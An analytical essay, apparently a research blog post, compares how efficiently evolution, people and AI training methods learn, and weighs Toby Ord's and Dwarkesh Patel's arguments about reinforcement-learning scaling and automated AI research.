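Description-length measures count what happens during learning. Blier and Ollivier imagine a sender who has 60,000 images of handwritten digits with their labels, and a receiver who has only the images. Without a model, sending the labels takes 60,000 × log₂ 10 bits, or about 199,000. With a "prequential" code, both parties train identical networks on the labels sent so far and use the networks' predictions to encode and decode the next batch. A label to which the network assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the messages get shorter as the network improves. Sending all the labels this way took 4,100 bits, about 2% of the total without a model. The 4,100 bits also convey the model, because the receiver ends up with the same trained network.

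Subtracting the bits that the final network would need to encode the same labels gives an estimate of what its parameters have learned about the data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) later supported this informal interpretation by proving that a quantity of this kind, the prequential regret, can bound the description length of the trained parameters. Fitting random labels no longer counts as learning, because a code has less than a one in a thousand chance of saving more than 11 bits on them.

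Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead subtract the final model's loss on new examples, so only learning that generalises counts. They also argue that a yes-or-no label can supply more than one bit about the underlying rule. In their example, only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes" for some input, so a "yes" supplies 10 bits. But the learner should expect a "yes" only once in 1,024 times, and the label supplies 0.011 bits on average. The example therefore doesn't raise the limit of one bit, on average, per right-or-wrong reward.

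Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, add an explicit target. If L(i) is the average loss after i examples and ε is the target loss, the surplus description length is

Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

They also define the ε-sample complexity as the smallest number of examples that brings the loss down to ε. If the loss is 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 bits after one, two, three and four examples and then stays at 0.1, the sample complexity for a target of 0.2 is 4 and the surplus is 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.3 bits.

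Their experiment on handwritten digits shows why the target loss is necessary. They trained small classifiers on raw pixels and on features from two pretrained networks. Features from a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits gave the lowest loss with 60 labelled images but the highest with 31,936. To reach a loss of 0.1, classifiers needed 3,395 images with the other network's features and 31,936 with raw pixels, a ratio of 9.4. Classifiers using the compressing network's features never reached that loss.

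These measures are easy to misread when the learners differ. Suppose the loss of two learners drops from 3 bits to 1, after 10 examples for one and after 100 for the other. The area between the loss curve and the final loss is 20 bits for the fast learner and 200 for the slow one. Whitney and colleagues would correctly interpret the larger area as less efficient learning. If the area were instead interpreted as information learned, the slow learner would seem to have learned ten times as much, although both ended up equally good.

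The bits also don't reflect how much a prediction matters. Donoway and colleagues note that a rule saving 1 bit on 1% of inputs adds only 0.01 bits per example on average, even if those are the inputs the user cares about. The calculation can't be done for natural selection, because a population of animals has no predictive loss to add up.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues try to measure the learnable structure in data directly. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

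|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity), and the remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy. A million random binary digits have an entropy of about a million bits but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every string the same probability. A string that just alternates 0 and 1 has little of either.

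Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change in steps according to their own state and that of their two neighbours. The model had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the pattern was so regular that the model learned it quickly, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. Rule 30 produced output that was effectively random for the model, with high entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54 fell between these extremes. The model kept improving as training continued, and epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, so the difference lies in what a limited observer can learn from their output.

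At a budget of 6×10¹⁸ FLOP, web text had more estimated epiplexity than chess games. Small images had the least, although they contained the most information overall, and more than 99% of that information was random to the model. This supports Gwern's view that the raw bit rate of the eyes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them, though a model that predicts pixels may miss structure that a child finds.

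Epiplexity still doesn't give an exchange rate between learners with different resources. When Finzi and colleagues gave another model enough compute to work through rule 54 step by step, it apparently learned to apply the short rule directly, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. The same data can therefore contain less structure for a learner with more compute. The estimates are also imprecise. The convenient method, which uses the area under the loss curve, typically gives figures several times higher than the more rigorous method, which trains a student model on a teacher's output.

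Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure whether or not it is relevant to a given task. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to measuring relevance. It defines a version of epiplexity that counts the bits an agent acquires, during an episode, about a hidden variable describing its environment. A benchmark's designers can specify such a variable, but nobody can specify one for a childhood or for 600 million years of evolution.

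### Testing both on a third task

A more practical approach is to give both learners a task that neither was trained for. Whitney and colleagues recommend that benchmarks for pretrained networks specify the task, the loss that counts as success, and a standard algorithm for learning the task. Researchers can then count the additional examples each network needs to reach that loss. They can't make a person learn with a standard algorithm, but they can compare the person's test scores with a network's.

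The result depends on the task researchers choose. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and the other with the board first. They then fine-tuned both models on two new tasks. The models were about equally accurate at solving chess puzzles, but the one trained with the board first was much better at estimating which side was ahead and by how much.

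Grammar tests such as BLiMP are the closest thing to a neutral task for comparing people and language models. The data ratio extrapolated from BLiMP was about 13, while for forming questions there may be no finite ratio. Even BLiMP isn't quite neutral, because language models are trained to judge which sentence is more probable.

Averaging over many tasks replaces the choice of task with a choice of weights, which can change the ranking. If learner A scores 90 and 30 on two tasks and learner B scores 50 and 60, A leads by 60 to 55 when the tasks count equally. If the second, harder task counts three times as much as the first, B leads by 57.5 to 45.

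### What the no-free-lunch theorem forbids

Averaging performance over every possible task can't rank search methods, because they all tie under Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem. According to *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019), the original version covers deterministic black-box searches, which see only the scores of the candidates they try, provided they never try the same candidate twice. Averaged over all possible objective functions on a given set of candidates, any two such searches perform equally well by any measure of the scores they find.

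If three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher who opens any two boxes gets each of the results 00, 01, 10 and 11 in two of those arrangements, even if the first result determines which box they open next. Every strategy therefore finds a 1 within two tries in six of the eight arrangements. Similarly, when an objective is drawn at random from all possible ones, earlier results don't help predict later ones.

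The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a universal efficiency ratio between evolution and any other black-box search. As *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) puts it informally, an algorithm that beats random search on one set of functions must do worse than it, on average, on all the others. But the theorem still allows large differences on practical problems. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if every function in a set is equally likely, all methods perform equally well on average only if shuffling the candidates' scores always produces another function in the set. Practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. A set of maps of gentle hills, for example, doesn't meet it, because shuffling the heights on one of them would usually produce a jagged map.

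*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a good deal of structure, and that the built-in preferences of neural networks match it well. This seems plausible given how many kinds of data the same networks can learn. But Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns that knowing real problems aren't uniformly distributed doesn't by itself show which algorithm suits them. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems. If two processes had different problems, a ratio between them therefore partly measures how well each suited its own.

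The theorem is less relevant to gradient-based training, because backpropagation uses the internal structure of the loss function as well as its value. It therefore isn't a black-box search, and its advantage over random perturbations doesn't conflict with the theorem. The theorem also compares methods by number of evaluations, so two that tie can still differ greatly in FLOP.

### Conclusions that survive different objectives

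One success proves that something is possible, whatever objective produced it. People reach adult competence after hearing and reading about 200 million words, so some learner can do this if it starts with a newborn's brain and has a human childhood. The proof doesn't depend on a conversion rate between people and models, but it doesn't show that researchers will find such a learner, or how many FLOP it would take.

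A ratio can also still give a bound when the direction of the mismatch is known. If a process reached a target while mostly pursuing something else, its budget is an upper limit on what the target requires. This is the argument for treating 10⁴¹ FLOP as an upper limit on the compute needed to repeat evolution, provided that evolution's success was repeatable. Similarly, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens has learned much more than grammar, so if it knows grammar as well as a five-year-old does, the data ratio for grammar is at most 800,000.

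A limit on the information in a training signal sets a minimum on the number of samples needed. If right-or-wrong rewards supply at most one bit each, a skill that requires 10,000 bits the learner lacks will take at least about 10,000 rewards. But dividing one signal's upper bound by another's doesn't bound the ratio of the information they actually supply, so counting bits alone couldn't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning.

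We can sometimes compare how two processes' resource needs grow with difficulty without knowing the exchange rate between their units. Suppose one process needs n generations to solve a problem of difficulty n, and another needs n² gradient steps. If one generation is equivalent to 1,000 gradient steps, the second process needs more resources once n exceeds 1,000. If one generation is equivalent to a million steps, this happens once n exceeds a million. At any fixed exchange rate, the second process needs more resources on sufficiently difficult problems.

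This argument requires growth rates that hold beyond the tested range and a measure of difficulty that applies to both processes. The number of parameters no longer looks like such a measure for evolution strategies, which have tuned models with billions of parameters using only 30 perturbed copies per step.

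## What the comparisons imply for the pace of AI improvement

Forecasts of AI progress depend on how fast the compute ratio between training methods grows, as well as on its size at one point. If reinforcement learning always needs a thousand times as much compute as pretraining to teach the same thing, the compute requirement rises by that factor only once, whereas if the ratio keeps growing, each further improvement takes more compute than the last. Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning scales this badly and will soon be too expensive to drive much progress.

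### Ord's case for a slowdown

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord takes his figures from charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. On the AIME mathematics competition, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 rose from about 20% to 80% when the model used 100 times as much compute to answer (inference compute). Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. In a later chart covering o1 and its successor o3, accuracy rose from 26% to 88% as training compute grew 10,000-fold. Ord concludes that a 10,000-fold increase in training compute raises accuracy about as much as a 100-fold increase in inference compute. The slopes he reads from the two training charts give factors of about 4,000 and 7,000, which he rounds up to 10,000.

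He then extends the comparison to pretraining. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two earlier estimates put a 100-fold increase in training compute on a par with a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. An equal jump from reinforcement learning would therefore take

100× pretraining ≈ 1,000× inference ≈ 1,000,000× reinforcement learning

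The last figure is sensitive to the ratio Ord uses, which is two orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning for each one of inference. If the ratio were 1.8 instead of two, the million would fall to about 250,000.

Scaling up reinforcement learning has added little to total training compute so far because developers started from a very small amount. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Multiplying that by 27 would only about double the model's total training compute. But once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5-fold. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps before costs became prohibitive. A further millionfold increase is out of reach,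 since xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs and a million times as many would be 200 billion.

Developers can still let models think for longer, but they pay for that every time someone uses the model. In the first reasoning models, reinforcement learning added about 1% to the cost of training, while most of the improvement came from answers roughly 30 times as long. Ord therefore expects further progress to raise the cost of running models more than the cost of training them.

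His evidence comes from one company and mostly from one benchmark. He also finds that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to perform equally well. His rule predicts this if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but he has no separate figure for GPT-5's training, so the comparison doesn't test the rule.

### Whether a low information yield changes the slope

Ord says this poor scaling fits the low number of bits per rollout that he calculated in his Oxford AIGI essay. However, a constant penalty can't make the slope shallower. Suppose that performance P rises with the logarithm of compute C:

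P = a + b log₁₀ C

If reinforcement learning needs k times as much compute to learn the same thing, C becomes C/k:

P = (a − b log₁₀ k) + b log₁₀ C

The whole curve moves down, but each tenfold increase in compute still adds b points. With k = 10,000, reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same score.

The slope falls only if the penalty grows during training, which may happen because rollouts get longer. If the nth rollout has cn tokens, the first n rollouts take about cn²/2 tokens in total. Compute therefore grows as n², so 100 times the compute produces only 10 times as many rollouts. If each tenfold increase in rollouts adds b points, each tenfold increase in compute adds only b/2. More generally, if length grows as n to the power q, the slope falls to b/(q + 1).

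DeepSeek-R1-Zero came close to this. Its responses grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over about 8,000 steps. The first 800 steps took about 740,000 tokens per rollout in the batch, and all 8,000 took about 38 million. Ten times as many steps therefore took 51 times as many tokens, which divides the slope by 1.7.

A halved slope would explain much of Ord's estimate, but not all of it. His figures imply that matching a tenfold increase in pretraining takes a 1,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, and lengthening rollouts account for two of those three orders of magnitude. With only those two, matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, rather than the million-fold increase he estimates.

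This calculation treats length only as a drawback, although longer reasoning also helps these models become more accurate. Developers can also cap response length, and once responses reach the cap, length no longer makes the penalty grow.

The penalty could also grow as a model starts to get most problems right, though a reward still carries about half as many bits at a pass rate of 90% as at 50%. Khatri and colleagues avoided much of this loss by dropping problems the model had solved at least 90% of the time. Running out of new problems might matter more, since repeated training on the same ones may improve test results less. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by holding the total amount of training fixed and varying the number of distinct problems. Using each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference,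 while using it 100 times led to overfitting. Developers can therefore reuse problems to some extent before they need many more.

### A slope, an offset and a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how language models improve during reinforcement learning. They fitted the pass rate R on held-out mathematics problems with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

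R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that training approaches. C_mid is the point at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how steeply it improves. A constant information penalty would multiply C_mid and leave B unchanged, while rollouts that lengthen linearly would halve B. Neither change affects A, which the dispute over slope and offset leaves out.

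With this formula, going from 20% to 80% of the eventual gain takes a 16^(1/B)-fold increase in compute. The best recipe in one set of experiments had a B of 2.01, so a fourfold increase was enough. Ord's 10,000-fold increase would correspond to a B of only 0.3, if accuracy on AIME rose from 0 to 100% along such a curve. Models in these experiments improved far more steeply than in Ord's charts, but the fitted ceiling of the best recipe was a pass rate of 61%. The benchmarks and models were different, so this doesn't refute his reading of OpenAI's results, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning has no single slope.

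Several changes to the recipe raised the ceiling on the pass rate. Computing the network's last layer with more precise arithmetic raised it from 52% to 61% in an early version. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed training at first but led to a higher final pass rate than more training at the shorter length would have reached. A larger model overtook the final performance of an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Better methods and larger models can therefore continue to bring progress after more training with a given recipe yields little further gain.

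Khatri and colleagues also predicted the later part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its first half. This is useful for planning, but it extends the curve by only a factor of two, and they tested the model on the same kind of problem it had trained on.

Other researchers have fitted different curves to similar data. Tan and colleagues trained 63 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the error rate fell as a power of compute. If the power is 0.1, for example, ten times as much compute cuts errors by 21%. Larger models learned faster, although the benefit of size shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. Meta reports that when it trained Muse Spark, a model released in April 2026, accuracy on the training problems rose with the logarithm of the number of training steps. A step with long rollouts takes up the same space on such a chart as a step with short ones, so the chart can't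 show whether longer rollouts flattened the curve.

Short runs aren't enough to determine whether accuracy follows a straight line against log compute or an S-shaped curve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs, and both fitted well. When they continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code flattened out as the S-shaped curve predicted. They also proved, for a simplified model of training, that either formula is a good approximation over a limited range. The straight line must fail eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

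The choice of metric also affects the slope. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two computer games. The average score didn't follow a curve they could extrapolate, so they compared agents in pairs on identical levels, counted the higher score as a win, and computed Elo ratings as in chess. The ratings rose by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other, which let them predict performance at budgets up to 100 times larger. On the usual Elo scale, an agent trained with ten times as much compute as another would beat it about 80% of the time. An apparent slowdown in average score may therefore reflect how the game awards points rather than how fast the agent is learning. But Zheng and colleagues doubt that every reinforcement-learning environment has such a scaling law,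 because the best model size in one of the games didn't always grow with the budget.

How developers divide their compute also matters. According to *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), the best number of attempts per problem increases with the budget and then levels off, so someone who kept the number fixed at a low value could measure a shallower slope than reinforcement learning can achieve. However, Khatri and colleagues found little difference in their own runs when they varied attempts per problem from 8 to 32 and kept the total batch the same.

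### Pretraining and reinforcement learning together

Ord's factor of a million applies if developers scale up reinforcement learning alone. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both pretraining and reinforcement learning, using chess because small models can learn it. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles.

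Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute also raised the score by more if the model had seen more games in pretraining. For example, if a tenfold increase added 5 points for one model and 7 for another with ten times the pretraining data, a 100-fold increase would add 10 points for the first and 14 for the second, which also started with a higher score.

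The best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model of 20 million parameters. Smaller budgets were better used on pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieved little from a weak starting point. Shen and colleagues found the same relationship between pretraining and the slope in a language model trained on mathematics, but they tested only one size, 1 billion parameters. If the relationship holds for much larger models, part of the gain from reinforcement learning depends on continued pretraining, and a slope measured on one model will underestimate the gains for its successors.

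These results are for single attempts. When the chess models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, reinforcement learning helped the larger ones little or not at all, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute.

Progress on the trained task may also be weak evidence of progress on other tasks. Ord had guessed that reinforcement learning would teach narrow skills, and the later evidence partly supports him. Tan and colleagues found that training models on mathematics improved their results on other mathematics tests but brought only marginal gains in code and science. Larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. The Qwen model's success rate on BoxNet, a task it hadn't trained on, rose from 3.8% to 9.9%.

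AI systems have kept improving quickly since Ord wrote, but that doesn't show that reinforcement learning is efficient. Suppose a capability index gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute multiplied by efficiency. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year and efficiency 2.5-fold, the index rises by about 9.5 points a year. It would rise just as fast if efficiency stopped improving and compute grew ninefold a year, but the compute would cost more. Steady improvement while spending rises quickly is therefore compatible with falling returns, and Ord's argument is about what happens when spending can no longer rise so fast.

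In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel complained that people were using the prestige of pretraining's scaling laws to justify optimistic forecasts about reinforcement learning, which he said had no well-fitted public trend. Khatri and colleagues had published such a fit two months earlier, and several more have appeared since. But these fits haven't been tested far beyond their data. The tests extend the curve about twofold in Khatri and colleagues' longest run and up to a hundredfold in Zheng and colleagues' games. The low information yield of reinforcement learning is weak evidence of a slowdown on its own. The increasing compute needed to scale it up seems to me a much better reason to expect one, unless better recipes keep raising the performance ceiling.

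### How much room the human example leaves

A more optimistic argument is that AI training must have a lot of room to improve, because people become competent with far less data than a language model uses. How much room depends on the resource measured, since the gap between a person and the largest training runs was about 200,000-fold in tokens but only about 350-fold in FLOP.

Researchers have measured gains in compute efficiency much more often than gains in data efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues examined an estimate that compute efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. At small scale, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. The table shows how long a 350-fold gain would take at these rates and at the two from the discussion of Cotra's forecast.

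| Source of the rate | Gain in compute efficiency per year | Years to gain a factor of 350 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 1.3-fold | 22 |
| Gains accounted for at small scale, 2012–2023 | at most 1.5-fold | at least 14 |
| The 22,000-fold estimate, 2012–2023 | 2.5-fold | 6.4 |
| Later estimate cited by Alexander | 3-fold | 5.3 |

These figures are illustrations, because past rates may not continue and the estimate of the brain's speed could be wrong by orders of magnitude. If the gap is ten times larger, the time in the last row becomes 7.4 years. Improvement also needn't stop at a person's compute efficiency, since nothing suggests that the brain is the most efficient learner possible.

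Individual companies sometimes report faster gains. Meta says that Muse Spark matches the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, released a year earlier, with less than a tenth of the compute. When a company compares a new model with its own previous one, part of the gain may come from catching up with competitors.

Training can become more compute-efficient without becoming more data-efficient, or the reverse. Khatri and colleagues reduced GPU idle time by letting the model generate new rollouts while it trained on earlier ones. This saves GPU-hours but doesn't make each rollout more informative. Tan and colleagues reused problems 25 times, which cuts the number of distinct problems to a twenty-fifth but saves no computation.

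Patel doubts that models have become much more data-efficient in recent years. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he attributes most progress to more and better data, including the solutions that models find through reinforcement learning. As evidence, he cites a report that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that competitors can collect data by querying a leading model but can't copy its training tricks that way, so data must matter more. His December 2025 essay undercuts this argument, because he suggests there that companies keep up with each other through poached staff, rumours and reverse engineering, all of which would spread training tricks too.

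A method that closes the data gap may not reduce the computation needed for training, since the brain seems to make up for its small amount of data with far more computation on each word. If a new method needed a thousandth of the data but a thousand times the computation on each token, a training run would take as much computation as before. Such a method would hardly speed up progress where text is plentiful and compute is the limit, but it could matter enormously where examples are scarce. Patel gives the example of robotics, where a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while robots still can't do complex, open-ended tasks after training on millions of hours of demonstrations.

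### Training once for billions of uses

Patel also argues that companies can afford to train a model very inefficiently because they train it once and then use it in billions of sessions. This is again the difference between total and marginal cost. It would never be worth training a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before writing a useful program, but it can be worth training a model that has to.

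The numbers support him for common tasks. Suppose a person completes eight tasks a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years, or 80,000 tasks. If that person took in 200 million words growing up, that is 2,500 words per task. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens reaches 2,500 tokens per task after 16 billion tasks. Once it has done more tasks than that, it has needed less training text per task than the person, even though it learns 200,000 times less efficiently.

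The calculation comes out very differently for skills that few people need. Patel describes a biologist whose work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model for that, but Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and nobody wants to build a training programme for every such task. If a model needs 5,000 labelled images to learn one laboratory's slides and the laboratory uses it 500 times, it needs ten labels per use. A new employee who learns from 20 examples and does the task 500 times needs 0.04 labels per use.

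He thinks most jobs consist largely of tasks like this, which differ between companies and even from day to day. If he is right, poor sample efficiency will slow the spread of AI through the economy much more than it slows progress on benchmarks, which mostly test skills that many users share. A model can pick up some local knowledge by reading a company's documents in context, so the obstacle is smaller where someone has written that knowledge down.

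### Research as a search for better learning methods

AI companies hope to avoid the problem by first automating AI research, so that the automated researchers can discover how to learn as efficiently as people do. Patel finds this implausible, because people have looked for such an algorithm for most of a century, and the systems that are supposed to find it lack the basic learning abilities of children. He adds that the companies' spending suggests they don't expect the plan to work soon, since they pay to train models on spreadsheets and slides, which an automated AI researcher wouldn't need. This evidence is weak, because a company can sell office skills to pay for its research.

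The main argument would also imply, wrongly, that natural selection couldn't have produced human learning, because natural selection can't learn from experience as a child does. A search process can find an ability it lacks if it runs enough trials, and the evolution anchor shows how many a blind search might take. In AI research a trial is an experiment, so the practical question is how many experiments an AI system would need.

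Those experiments take a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues tested individual changes in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combinations in runs of 16,000. Their study's total of 400,000 GPU-hours would be enough for 100 of the shorter runs or 25 of the longer ones. TTT-Discover could make 25,600 attempts at its GPU program because it scored each one by timing it. Running that many 4,000-hour experiments would take 256 times the compute of the entire study. So we should expect AI systems to make faster progress on speeding up training code than on improving learning methods whose value shows only after a long run.

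Random variation between runs means that detecting small improvements takes many runs. Khatri and colleagues repeated one recipe three times and put the margin of error for the ceiling at 0.02. If that is one standard deviation, detecting an improvement of 0.04 at two standard errors takes two runs of each recipe, and detecting an improvement of 0.01 takes 32 runs of each. At 16,000 GPU-hours per run, the second comparison would take about a million GPU-hours, even for an AI researcher that thinks a thousand times faster than a human.

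Scaling laws let researchers learn about large runs from small ones. If Zheng and colleagues' hundredfold extrapolation worked for language models, the compute for one large experiment would be enough for a hundred small ones. But small experiments can mislead when the better method starts more slowly. Suppose two recipes both start at a pass rate of 20% and have B = 2. The first has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60% and makes half its gain by 3,000. A small experiment would favor the first, even though the second does better with enough compute.

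| GPU-hours | Recipe with the 50% ceiling | Recipe with the 60% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 24% |
| 4,000 | 48% | 46% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 59% |

Anyone who compares final scores after 4,000 hours picks the wrong recipe. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this, in which methods that led at small budgets lost at large ones. Fitting the whole curve can reveal which recipe has the higher ceiling, so it gets more information from the same runs. GEPA saved rollouts in a similar way by reading what had happened in each attempt. An AI system that can read thousands of papers and analyse every training curve might need far fewer experiments than one that learns only from scores, although none of these results measures how many fewer.

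Searches for learning methods can also exploit a faulty test, as evolution did on Oved and colleagues' database task. In AI research, a method might similarly score well because test problems leaked into its training data. Checking for this takes more experiments or human attention, which limits how much easily generated ideas can speed up the whole process.

### When faster research would feed on itself

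If better AI systems speed up the research that improves them, progress could accelerate. Whether it does depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, each doubling makes research 40% faster, and each further doubling requires 60% more work than the last. The second doubling then takes 1.6/1.4 = 1.14 years, and progress slows. If each doubling instead makes research 60% faster and the next requires 40% more work, the second doubling takes 1.4/1.6 = 0.875 years, and every later doubling is faster still. At that rate, an infinite number of doublings would take only eight years in total, so in practice progress would run into physical limits or a shortage of compute before then.

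A shortage of compute for experiments makes acceleration less likely. If half of a research project's time goes to waiting for experiments, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the speed. Better algorithms can relieve this by reducing the compute each experiment needs, but researchers who want the best models tend to use the freed compute for larger experiments. Counting the code that AI systems write therefore doesn't measure how much AI improvements speed up further improvements. A better sign would be each doubling of efficiency taking less time than the last on a fixed experimental budget.

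Patel expects a different feedback loop to matter more. Copies of a model would work in many jobs, learn from experience, and send what they learned back to a shared model. No human workforce can combine its experience this way. On-policy distillation can already transfer a strategy using a small fraction of the compute needed to find it, so sharing what the copies learn might also take fairly little compute. Learning on the job is the harder part, and at the end of 2025 Patel thought it could be another five to ten years before models do it as well as people.

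He doesn't expect the first company that makes progress to pull far ahead of the others, partly because the thousandth copy in a given job will learn less that is new than the first did. For instance, if useful knowledge grows as the number of copies to the power 0.3, increasing the copies from a thousand to a million multiplies that knowledge by only about eight.
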